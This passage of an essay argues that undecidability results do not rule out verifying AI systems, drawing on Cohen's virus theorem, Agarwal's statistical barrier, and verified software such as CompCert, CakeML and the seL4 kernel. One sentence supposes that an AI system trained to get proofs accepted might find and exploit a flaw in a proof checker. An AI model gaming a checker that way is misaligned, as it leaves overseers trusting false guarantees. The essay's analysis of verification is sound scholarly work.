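Computer scientists were proving undecidability results about everyday software decades before anyone applied them to superintelligence. Fred Cohen proved one of the best known in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, and showed that no detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus.

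Suppose that someone has written `is_virus`, which always returns the right answer. In modern notation, Cohen's counterexample is:

```
def contrary_virus():
    if is_virus(contrary_virus):
        return                     # infect nothing
    else:
        infect_other_programs()    # copy this program into others
```

If the detector returns True, `contrary_virus` infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector returns False, `contrary_virus` copies itself into other programs, so it is a virus. The detector is wrong in both cases. `contrary_virus` is the `contrary` program from the halting proof, with infection in place of looping.

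Cohen couldn't have just cited Rice's theorem, because being a virus is not a semantic property. Whether a program copies itself depends partly on its own text, and programs with different texts can compute the same function. His self-referential argument works without the theorem.

The proof rules out a virus detector that is both sound and complete. A detector that never passes a virus is easy to write, because it can reject every program that contains an instruction for changing files. But it would also reject installers, updaters and word processors. Cohen recognised that isolation would work too, since a virus cannot enter a computer that accepts nothing from outside. Such a computer, like an isolated superintelligence, would be much less useful.

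However, Cohen's result is no reason to doubt that a particular calculator is harmless. A calculator whose code cannot change other programs cannot infect them. Similar undecidability results about optimising compilers and about access control in operating systems are likewise no reason to doubt a particular compiler or operating system.

Some people accept that AI and ordinary software face the same limits but draw a pessimistic conclusion. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, a paper for a computing-education conference in November 2026, recommends that teachers discuss the ethical consequences of Rice's theorem straight after proving it. He groups together automated content moderation, automated code review and the verification of "aligned" AI. He writes that Rice's theorem means their guarantees "can never be total", although people often treat them as engineering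 problems that enough effort will solve.

This is correct for a code-review tool whose makers promise the right verdict on every program. It is too strong for a sound verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", because the verifier's guarantee holds fully for every program it passes. Content moderation doesn't belong in the group, because a moderation system classifies posts and Rice's theorem is about classifying programs by what they compute. Moderation is difficult mainly because people disagree about which posts break the rules and struggle to write the rules down.

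Dougherty also suggests a useful question for students: which products come with claims that, taken literally, would require deciding a semantic property of arbitrary programs? One example would be a company's claim that its scanner can identify every unsafe AI. Proving one property of one model wouldn't require this, though a company that claimed to have done so would still have to produce the proof.

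### Testing a program and reading it

Agarwal offers a second, "statistical barrier" that doesn't depend on Rice's theorem or NP-completeness. Her theorem says that no verifier can be sound, fast and complete if alignment depends on behaviour over an unlimited set of inputs. If she is right, faster algorithms would not help. The theorem also looks harder to answer with a parity argument, because her example is an extremely simple system instead of a contrived program that runs a Turing machine.

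The system has a single parameter, the threshold θ. It takes a number `x` between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if `x` is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the possible inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05.

A system with θ = 0.04, which is aligned, and one with θ = 0.06, which isn't, behave differently only on inputs from just above 0.04 up to 0.06. A fast verifier has time for only a limited number of queries, where a query means choosing an input and observing the output. If all its queries fall outside that interval, the two systems produce identical outputs. The verifier must then either pass both, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete.

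Agarwal also calculates how much a verifier must miss. With *n* queries, at least one gap between neighbouring queries (or between a query and the end of the range) is at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject aligned systems across at least half of it, a width of at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)). For example, nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell apart thresholds below 0.1, so a sound verifier has to reject every aligned system.

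But this calculation fixes the verifier's queries first and then puts the boundary where those queries work worst. In the example, the verifier knows the boundary is 0.05, so it can make a single query at `x` = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is 0.05 or more, so the only aligned system the verifier misses is the one with θ exactly 0.05. If the computer stores θ to four decimal places, a query at 0.0501 removes even that exception, because it returns 1 exactly when θ is at most 0.05.

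More fundamentally, the proof fails where Agarwal infers that two systems must receive the same verdict because they answered every query the same way. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input, and the system consists of one number, θ. A verifier can read θ and check whether θ ≤ 0.05 in one step, so it is sound, complete and fast for this class of systems. A time limit restricts how many queries a verifier can make, but it doesn't stop the verifier from reading θ.

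To apply the parity argument, we can replace the classifier with a sorting routine. If a routine correctly sorts any finite number of test lists, someone could write another that behaves identically on those lists but returns one longer list unsorted. A tester can't distinguish the two by their outputs on the test lists. A sound verifier that relied only on queries would therefore have to reject every correct sorting routine.

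Yet Agarwal herself uses sorting as an example of software that people can prove correct, and they find such proofs by reading the algorithm. If her argument allows reading the algorithm for sorting, she needs to explain why it doesn't for AI.

The statistical barrier does hold for someone who can send inputs to a system and see its outputs but has no access to its code or parameters. This describes many outside testers of commercial AI models, and also anyone who tests a sorting routine without seeing the code. Agarwal's trilemma doesn't depend on this barrier, because her semantic barrier is enough to support it. The remaining argument is about how hard it is to read a large network. Reading one threshold is easy, and reading billions of parameters may be practically impossible, but a proof about queries can't show how hard that is.

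### Lists of every finite length

The reply to Melo and colleagues that uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem also looks stronger than the basic argument, because it applies to finite machines. It treats each possible hardware configuration as a finite structure and concludes that nobody can guarantee an AI's safety across all of them.

A list of numbers is a finite structure too, made up of positions in a certain order and the values at those positions. There are infinitely many possible lists, and a claim that a routine sorts all of them is a claim about every finite case. If Trakhtenbrot's theorem ruled out guarantees across all finite hardware, it would also rule out guarantees across all finite lists. But here is a routine with a short proof that it sorts every list:

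```
def insertion_sort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    rest = insertion_sort(items[:-1])    # sort all but the last item
    return insert(items[-1], rest)       # put the last item in its place
```

A list with no items or one item is already in order. Suppose the routine correctly sorts every list of *n* items. Given a list of *n* + 1 items, it sorts the first *n*, then inserts the last one just before the first larger item, or at the end if none is larger. Nothing before the inserted item is larger than it, and everything after it is larger, so the whole list is in order and no item is missing. So if the routine works for one length, it works for the next, and the same proof therefore covers every length, whether ten items or a billion.

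Hardware can still matter, as a well-known bug shows. Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported in 2006 that the binary search routine in Java's standard library could fail on arrays of about a billion items or more. The routine finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle. Jon Bentley had published a proof of the algorithm in the 1980s, but the proof assumed that whole numbers have no maximum size. In Java they do, so adding two large positions to find the middle could produce a negative number. Few computers in the 1980s could have held an array that long.

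So a guarantee can fail when software moves to a bigger machine, and supporters of the Trakhtenbrot reply are right to worry about that. But the failure came from a false assumption about the size of numbers, and programmers fixed it by changing how the routine calculates the middle. They didn't need an algorithm that lists every truth about finite structures. Someone who thinks AI is different has to identify a feature of AI that prevents this kind of repair.

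### Three questions for any proposed difference

The substitutions suggest three questions to ask about any disanalogy between AI and ordinary software:

- Does the impossibility proof use the feature? The size of a superintelligence, for example, plays no part in the theorem, since `halt_miscompile` needs only two instructions to make the same proof work.
- Do verified programs share the feature? If they do, it doesn't prevent verification by itself. An unlimited range of inputs, for instance, can't be what makes AI unverifiable, because `insertion_sort` accepts lists of any length.
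- Does the feature affect decidability, cost or specification? A feature affects decidability if it determines whether any algorithm can settle every case, cost if it makes a proof or check take longer, and specification if it makes the requirement harder to write down. Arguments from the halting problem and Rice's theorem need a difference in decidability. A difference in cost or specification could still make AI much harder to verify than a compiler, but people who claim one need evidence about actual systems and requirements, which neither theorem supplies.

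## Check the result against verified compilers

A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. No algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. Compiler correctness depends on this undecidable question, so compilers are a demanding test of the parity argument's fourth step, that researchers have formally verified some of these systems.

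### Equivalent programs and perfect compilers

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same way on every input. Suppose that someone has written `same`, which always determines whether two programs are equivalent. For any Turing machine `T` and input `I`, we can write:

```
def p():
    T(I)         # run T on I, discard the result
    return 3

def q():
    return 3
```

If `T` stops on `I`, both programs return 3. If it doesn't, `p` never returns. So `same(p, q)` would return True exactly when `T` stops on `I`, which would solve the halting problem.

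A contributor to comp.compilers, an online discussion group, once wished for a program that could compare two pieces of assembly code (machine instructions in readable form) in this way. A reply, *Program Equivalence (was Interesting summary of compiler optimzation testing)*, correctly objects that no program can do this in general. Its example is a program that prints 3 and stops, and another that loops for ever. A limit on handling all programs need not apply to a particular one, so the reply is wrong to conclude that we cannot tell that the second one loops. A comment added to the reply points out that an interesting part of the problem may still be solvable.

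The same limit applies to optimisation, in which a compiler makes a program smaller or faster without changing what it does. A perfect compiler would always output the shortest program equivalent to its input. We could give it a program that only runs `T` on `I`. The output would be a single instruction that jumps back to itself forever if `T` never stops, and something else if `T` stops. We could therefore solve the halting problem by checking the output, so no perfect compiler can exist.

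It follows that anyone can improve on any correct optimising compiler `opt`. Since `opt` isn't perfect, there is some program `P` with a shorter equivalent, `P_short`, that `opt` misses. Then this compiler is better:

```
def better_opt(program):
    if program == P:
        return P_short
    return opt(program)
```

`better_opt` beats `opt` on `P` and matches it everywhere else. Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers, because their work will never be finished. But `better_opt` is also correct if `opt` is, so the theorem implies an endless series of better compilers without giving any reason to doubt that they are correct.

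A compiler doesn't need to decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, because it produces one of them itself. It can make only the changes it can show are safe and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

### What the CompCert theorem guarantees

CompCert is a compiler for C, the language of most operating system kernels and much aircraft software. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it at the French research institute INRIA and proved most of it correct in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq).

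The theorem concerns what the outside world can observe when a program runs. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), distinguishes three outcomes: the program stops, it runs for ever, or it "goes wrong" by doing something that the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A behaviour consists of one of these outcomes together with a record of all the program's input and output. For a source program S, compiled code C and behaviour B, the theorem is:

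```
For all S, all C, and every B that is not "going wrong":
    if compile(S) succeeds and produces C, and S has behaviour B,
    then C has behaviour B.
```

The theorem does not cover source programs that go wrong, because requiring S and C to behave identically in every case would be too strict. If a source program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler may remove the division, and the compiled program then runs normally where the source program would have crashed.

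The theorem also doesn't cover programs that the compiler rejects. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, just as a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound. Other evidence is therefore needed to show that CompCert is useful. According to CompCert's manual, it accepts almost all of standard C, and its code for 64-bit ARM processors runs about 90% as fast as code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation.

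Running for ever counts as a behaviour, so CompCert's theorem covers programs that never stop. If the source program S runs for ever, so does the compiled program C. No algorithm can determine which source programs run for ever, but CompCert can preserve this behaviour without determining which programs have it.

### A simulation proof for one optimisation

To see how this is possible, consider dead-code elimination, which removes calculations whose results the program never uses. Here is an example:

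```
1   x = a * b
2   x = a + 1
3   print(x)
```

Line 2 overwrites `x` before anything reads the result of line 1, so the compiler can replace line 1 with an instruction that does nothing. A variable is live at a given point in a program if the program may still read its current value. After line 1, `a` is live but `x` is not.

The proof runs the original and the optimised program side by side and keeps track of a relation between them. We might first require every variable to have the same value in both. That fails after line 1, where only the original has stored a new value in `x`. The relation that works is that both programs are at the same line and agree on every live variable. It holds at the start, because both programs receive the same input. Each step then preserves it:

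- If the compiler kept the instruction, both programs carry it out. Any variable that the instruction reads was live just before it, so both read the same values, compute the same result and print the same output. If the instruction is a branch, both take it the same way.
- If the compiler removed the instruction, the original changes one variable and the optimised program changes nothing. That variable isn't live afterwards, so the two programs still agree on all the live ones.

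By induction, the programs match after any number of steps, so either both stop at the same point or both run forever. This is called a simulation proof. The intermediate language CompCert uses here had only eight kinds of instruction when Leroy described it, so checking a few cases covers infinitely many programs.

The compiler also has to work out which variables are live, meaning that their values might be needed later. Answering this exactly is also undecidable, because if a program prints `x` only when some condition holds, no algorithm can always determine whether the condition will ever hold. CompCert avoids the problem by treating `x` as live if any path through the code reads it. It will therefore keep some calculations that no run ever uses, which wastes a little time but can't change the output. Leroy proves that the set of live variables includes every variable the program might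 need, but doesn't try to prove that the set is as small as possible.

CompCert's translation is a chain of such passes, each with its own proof. There were 14 in 2009, linked by eight intermediate languages, and there are now 15. If every pass preserves behaviour, the whole chain does. Leroy put the project at 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. The compiler's own algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proofs the remaining 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2011, the total had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy 2011, *Verifying a compiler*).

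### Check each translation and refuse when unsure

Some parts of a compiler are too complicated to prove correct directly. An alternative is translation validation, in which a second program, the validator, checks each translation after the compiler has made it:

```
def checked_compile(source):
    output = compile(source)           # nobody has verified this
    if validate(source, output):       # proved correct
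        return output
    return error
```

If the developers have proved that the two programs are equivalent whenever `validate` returns True, then `checked_compile` satisfies the CompCert theorem, however many bugs `compile` contains. Leroy notes that a validator must sometimes return False for a correct translation, because equivalence is undecidable. When that happens, the user gets an error message instead of machine code. `checked_compile` doesn't have to decide equivalence in every case.

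CompCert uses this method to assign variables to registers, a processor's few, very fast storage locations. Two variables whose values are needed at the same time must not share a register. Finding a good assignment amounts to colouring a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem). CompCert's colouring routine would also be difficult to prove correct. A short program can easily check a finished colouring by examining each connection. The developers proved this checker correct and left the colouring routine unverified.

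The checker decides whether the colouring obeys the rules, which is a narrower question than equivalence. It always returns the right answer, so a rejection here means that the colouring routine has a bug. The checker would reject every bad colouring no matter who wrote the routine, even if it was a language model.

The developers of the seL4 kernel rely on the same idea when they check the machine code that GCC produces from their verified source.

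### How CakeML compiles itself

The CompCert proof is about functions written in Coq's language. To produce a runnable compiler, Coq translates those functions into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns the result into machine code. The translation into OCaml, called extraction, is part of the trusted computing base. Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Œuf*, describe extraction as "a large complicated process" and offer a verified compiler for part of Coq's language to replace it.

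CakeML, which Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues introduced in 2014, closes the gap by compiling itself. It translates a language from the ML family all the way to the bytes that a processor executes. Its developers work in a proof assistant called HOL4, and the argument has four steps:

1. They define the compiler as a mathematical function, `compile`, and prove that for every CakeML program, the machine code behaves as the program does, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.
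2. A tool converts `compile` into a program in the CakeML language and produces a proof that this program computes the function.
3. They apply `compile` to that program inside HOL4, which justifies each step of the calculation by logical rules. The result is a theorem that `compile`, given its own source code, returns one particular sequence of bytes.
4. By step 1, those bytes behave as the source program does. By step 2, that program computes `compile`. So the bytes are a correct CakeML compiler.

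Anyone can then run those bytes without trusting a separate compiler. The trusted computing base still includes HOL4, the mathematical description of the processor, and the code that connects the program to the operating system.

CakeML also shows that a program can receive its own text without causing a contradiction, because it only translates that text. In the halting proof, the contradiction arises because `contrary` obtains a verdict on itself and then does the opposite.

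Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, are not convinced that avoiding extraction to OCaml makes a compiler safer. OCaml's compiler has many users, who are likely to run into its bugs, while a code generator built for a few proof projects gets much less testing. They also mention a bug in CakeML on MIPS-64 processors, involving a number too large to fit in its field in the instruction.

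### Random testing with Csmith

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known independent test of CompCert. The researchers wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and spent three years using it to look for compiler bugs. Each generated program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

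This works only if each test program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice that it leaves to the compiler, so Csmith has to avoid programs whose results depend on them.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

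CompCert was no exception at first. One of the programs that it got wrong was this:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0. This bug and five others like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified passes.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. The description set no limit on the size of a number inside a certain instruction, but the real processor allows only 16 bits. The proof was correct for the processor as described, so it didn't prevent CompCert from generating an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in 16 bits. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong code reached a user.

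After CompCert's developers made corrections, Yang and colleagues tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six CPU-years and found no more cases of it generating wrong code. They found no errors in its optimisation passes, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, which may account for part of the difference. The six front-end bugs provide a fairer comparison, because the verified and unverified code belonged to the same compiler. At the time, Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the testing did not show how CompCert handles them.

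### Where the later bugs were

A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything the CompCert proof assumes, in the official releases and two modified versions. None of the problems they describe was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands some instructions into several simpler ones and prints the result as assembly code.

These were ordinary programming mistakes. In one modified version, the compiler printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. In the official releases, a routine for copying memory silently produced wrong code on four types of processor because of a faulty test for whether two registers were the same. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend testing this stage systematically. CakeML's approach of proving everything down to machine code would cover this stage too, though a wrong description of the processor could still cause errors.

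They also found cases where CompCert could have produced wrong code despite a valid proof. Some instructions overwrite registers as a side effect, and CompCert's specification did not list all of those registers. No release seems to have produced wrong code as a result, because the compiler did not keep anything important in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that stored important values there, and every proof would still have succeeded.

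Coq has bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found about one critical bug in it per year. They think it very unlikely that the developers of CompCert would hit such a bug by accident, fail to notice, and end up with a false theorem. That would be less reassuring if the proofs came from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, since it might find and use a flaw that honest authors would never stumble on.

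This record supports Yampolskiy's claim that checking never leads to complete certainty, but it also shows how much engineers can gain without that certainty. Monniaux and Boulmé put the number of bugs in CompCert releases many orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers, and the bugs occurred only in parts that the developers could name in advance.

Aviation engineers now rely on that difference. CompCert's qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and ATR 72 passenger aircraft was announced in March 2026. For the first time, the developers of critical aircraft software could claim credit towards certification for their choice of compiler.

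Researchers have also begun to cover hardware faults in the proof. Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* documents 2025 work on verified protection against attackers who deliberately disturb a processor. One measure protects loaded data from corruption by duplicating loads from memory.

### What the proofs cover and what they leave out

Alfonseca and colleagues claim that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. But CompCert accepts nearly all C programs, and its theorem assumes unlimited memory, which lets C express any Turing machine. If someone wrote `halt_harm` in C, CompCert would translate it correctly without determining whether `T` stops.

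The CakeML compiler is a program in a Turing-complete language, and its correctness theorem covers all of its infinitely many possible inputs. It has this proof even though no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program in that language is a correct compiler. The verified part of CompCert, by contrast, is written in Coq, where every function must stop. Its developers sometimes ensure this by making certain searches give up after 10^12 rounds. A defender of the impossibility argument could therefore say that CompCert escapes Rice's theorem by avoiding Turing-complete languages, but this objection does not apply to CakeML.

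Both theorems omit a good deal. CompCert's definition of behaviour leaves out running time and memory use, so a correctly compiled program could still respond too slowly to control an aircraft. CompCert's theorem also assumes that requests for memory always succeed. It excludes about 10% of the compiler's algorithms, including those that assemble the code and link it with other files, and it doesn't guarantee that the compiled code will work with code from another compiler.

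A correct compiler does not make the source program correct either. If a program contains a mistake that C allows, CompCert preserves the mistake. CompCert would also translate a computer virus faithfully.

Compilers have an unusually convenient specification, because every source program defines what its compiled code must do. Nobody has an equally precise definition of what an AI system must do to be harmless. This could make AI much harder to verify, but it can't be used to defend the impossibility proof, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has already written perfect rules against harm.

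The CompCert theorem does not test Assumption 2, because that assumption requires a program that can run any other program, and CompCert only translates programs.

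## Check the result against kernels, which run programs nobody has checked

A kernel, unlike CompCert, runs other people's programs. When someone installs an app, the kernel has to run a program that the kernel's developers have never seen, and protect everything else on the computer from it. Kernels are therefore a good test of Assumption 2. They also have their own impossibility theorem, from 1976.

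### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can predict how access rights will spread through a computer system. They describe the system with a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (something that acts, such as a running program) and a column for each object (something that subjects act on, such as a file). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Subjects count as objects too, since one program may have rights over another. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe execute the first and read the second:

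| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | | | own | own |
| **Joe** | | | execute | read |

A protection system is a finite set of rights together with a finite set of commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then follows a fixed list of simple operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. Commands contain no loops and cannot call each other. For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it:

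```
def confer_read(owner, friend, file):
    if "own" in m[owner, file]:
        m[friend, file].add("read")
```

A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacks it. Taken literally, this definition makes almost every useful system unsafe, because owners can share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table, then checking whether the right could spread without their help.

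### A Turing machine built from access rights

Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every protection system and starting table, whether the table is safe. They do so by making a table imitate a Turing machine:

1. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which records the order of the cells.
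2. If a tape cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself.
3. The subject for the cell that the machine is currently reading also has a right over itself named after the machine's current state, such as q.
4. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command.

Suppose one rule is "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and go into state p". The command is:

```
def move_left(s, t):    # s is the cell to the left of t
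    if "own" in m[s, t] and "q" in m[t, t] and "X" in m[t, t]:
        m[t, t].remove("q")
        m[t, t].remove("X")
        m[t, t].add("Y")
        m[s, s].add("p")
```

Another kind of command creates a new subject when the machine moves past the last cell it has used. At most one command can change the table at any moment, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right named after the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always determine whether this right will appear would solve the halting problem.

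The result also holds for a single protection system, whose commands never change. If the table simulates a universal machine, no algorithm can determine which starting tables are safe. If commands cannot create anything, the number of possible tables is finite, so the question is decidable. It is still PSPACE-complete, like the safety of the bounded agents that Franco and Gershenson describe.

Harrison and colleagues anticipated the parity argument. They wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification", who only need to consider restricted or individual cases. They compared the problem with ambiguity in grammars, where a grammar is ambiguous if the same text can be parsed in two ways. No algorithm can identify every ambiguous grammar, but people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. Most programming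 languages pass a standard test for this. Passing proves that a grammar is unambiguous, but some unambiguous grammars fail, so the test is sound but incomplete.

### Rules that make leaks predictable

The 1976 paper identifies one decidable class, in which every command performs a single operation. This is too restrictive for real systems. Even creating a file in Unix takes two operations, one to create the file and another to record its owner.

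Harrison and colleagues argued that safety is decidable in this class because the shortest sequence of commands leading to a leak has a maximum length, so a checker can try every sequence up to that length. But in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard the problem is. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step, which assumed that removing rights could never contribute to a leak. Under Harrison and colleagues' definition, removing a right from a cell and putting it back counts as a leak.

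In the same year, according to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder described a more useful restriction, under which a checker can determine a system's security in time proportional to the system's size. Their work became the take-grant model, in which existing rights can spread in only two ways. A subject with a "take" right over another can copy that subject's rights, and a subject with a "grant" right over another can give that subject its own rights. A checker follows these take and grant links from one subject to the next to find all the rights a subject could ever obtain.

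Subjects in the take-grant model can create new subjects without limit, so unlimited creation alone doesn't make safety undecidable. The commands in the 1976 proof can also test for any combination of rights, which is how they simulate a Turing machine's rules. Take-grant has only a few fixed rules, and its designers chose them to have predictable effects.

### How seL4 controls access

The seL4 kernel, which researchers in Sydney developed and first proved correct in 2009, uses similar rules. It is a microkernel, meaning it contains only what cannot work outside the kernel. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs.

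A program on seL4 can affect something outside itself only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and the operations the holder may perform on it. A program's capabilities correspond to its row in the access matrix. Five of the kernel's six system calls (the requests a program can make to it) require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the program's turn on the processor.

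Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain how the proofs use these capabilities. A real system may contain thousands of objects, so the designer sorts them into a few labelled groups and writes a policy stating which groups may read from, write to or send messages to which others. The proofs require the policy to meet conditions adapted from take-grant. No group may have a grant right over another, and an untrusted program may not fully control anything outside its own group.

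These conditions exclude some safe systems, such as one where a trustworthy program has a grant right and never misuses it. The developers therefore apply the theorem only to untrusted programs and verify the trusted ones separately. They don't need an algorithm that predicts every possible leak, because the policy rules out the transfers that would make prediction difficult.

### From specification to machine code

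The main seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification allows and nothing else. Its developers call this relation refinement: one description of a system refines another if everything the first can do is something the second permits. They worked with four descriptions:

- The abstract specification describes what each system call does without explaining how. For example, it lets the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, choose any program that is ready.
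- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The developers generated it from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is easy to translate into mathematics.
- The C code is the kernel itself, which they wrote by hand so that it would run fast.
- The binary is the machine code that the processor executes.

They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the C code refines the executable specification, and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Both are simulation proofs, like the proof about dead code in CompCert. Automated tools then show that the binary refines the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

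Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that every step must preserve. For instance, the kernel keeps some records in lists where each item points to the next and previous items. The developers had to prove that those pointers always match and that no code elsewhere in the kernel damages them.

The proofs allow a running user program to change any memory it can access, in any way. Klein and colleagues did not analyse what programs are likely to do, so the proofs cover every program, including malicious ones and ones nobody has written yet.

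### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allowed programs to interfere with each other. Klein and colleagues therefore proved several security properties of the specification itself.

Authority confinement means that if the rights in the system are within the policy before a kernel call, they are still within it afterwards. Integrity means that a kernel call changes only what the policy allows the current program to change. Together, these properties guarantee by induction that no untrusted program can alter anything outside its authority, however long it runs.

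Confidentiality is more complicated, because a single run cannot show what a program has learned. If a program's memory changes from 0 to 1, the 1 might or might not depend on someone else's password. So the proof compares two runs. Their starting states look identical to the program, and to any program currently allowed to send it information, but may differ in every other way. The proof must show that the two states still look identical to the program after each step, which means nothing it sees can depend on the hidden differences.

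The original kernel failed this test. Its scheduler could choose what to run next based on other programs' activity, which would let a program learn about that activity from when its own turns came. The developers changed the scheduler so that groups of programs take turns in a fixed order.

They also had to tighten the specification. Suppose that a specification says a program may set `v1` to either 0 or 1. This code obeys it:

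```
if secret:
    v1 = 0
else:
    v1 = 1
```

Anyone who can read `v1` now knows whether `secret` is true. A specification that leaves a choice open also allows that choice to depend on a secret, so the developers removed every such choice that a program could observe.

### What the proofs cost and cover

The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to its creators at Trustworthy Systems, a research group at UNSW Sydney. They verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 27 lines of proof per line of code, compared with just over five for CompCert.

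Klein and colleagues estimate that designing, writing and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving that it matched its specification took about 20 person-years, 9 on general tools and 11 on seL4 itself. Integrity and authority confinement took only 7.4 more person-months to prove, because the developers could prove them about the abstract specification and carry the result over to the C code. Confidentiality took about 41 person-months, including the changes to the scheduler and the specification.

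Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the proofs have grown to well over a million lines and that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, which makes a similar proof about all of Linux unrealistic by these methods. This limit on effort would apply to any large program, whether or not it was an AI.

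The guarantee also depends on the processor and on which features are switched on. The table combines seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and more recent announcements in seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. It shows the strongest results for each type of processor in 2026:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
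|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except a faster route for messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, except a faster route for messages | No | No | No |

Not every processor-specific version has all of these proofs. A version for systems that combine urgent and less urgent tasks, such as those in cars, now has a proof on RISC-V that its C code matches the specification. Work on a proof for 64-bit Arm continues. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the verification still covered only kernels that use a single processor core.

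seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains in the trusted computing base. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the hardware, and the code that manages the processor's caches. They also assume that no device writes directly to memory without permission. The confidentiality proof does not cover information that a program could deduce from how long things take.

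The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* says that nobody has found a functional defect in seL4's verified code since 2009. The unverified code has had defects, and the foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one in cache handling that could crash even verified versions. The next release followed an audit of the unverified code, for which Anthropic reported several of the problems.

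### A verified hypervisor

The seL4 developers designed their kernel for verification from the beginning. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021) describes how researchers at Columbia University instead verified part of an existing system, KVM, which lets Linux run several virtual machines at once. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and cloud companies use virtual machines to run different customers' software on the same hardware.

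KVM is part of the Linux kernel, which is too big to verify. To build SeKVM, the researchers moved the code that protects virtual machines into a core of a few thousand lines, and proved in Coq that this core keeps each machine's data private and intact. The guarantee holds even if an attacker takes control of the rest of KVM and Linux, which the proof does not cover. SeKVM also works on computers with several processor cores. It does not guarantee that a virtual machine keeps running, since the unverified code can stop scheduling it.

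Neither proof depends on what the hosted programs do. A cloud company's customers can run whatever they like, including programs whose behaviour no algorithm can predict.

### The test of Assumption 2

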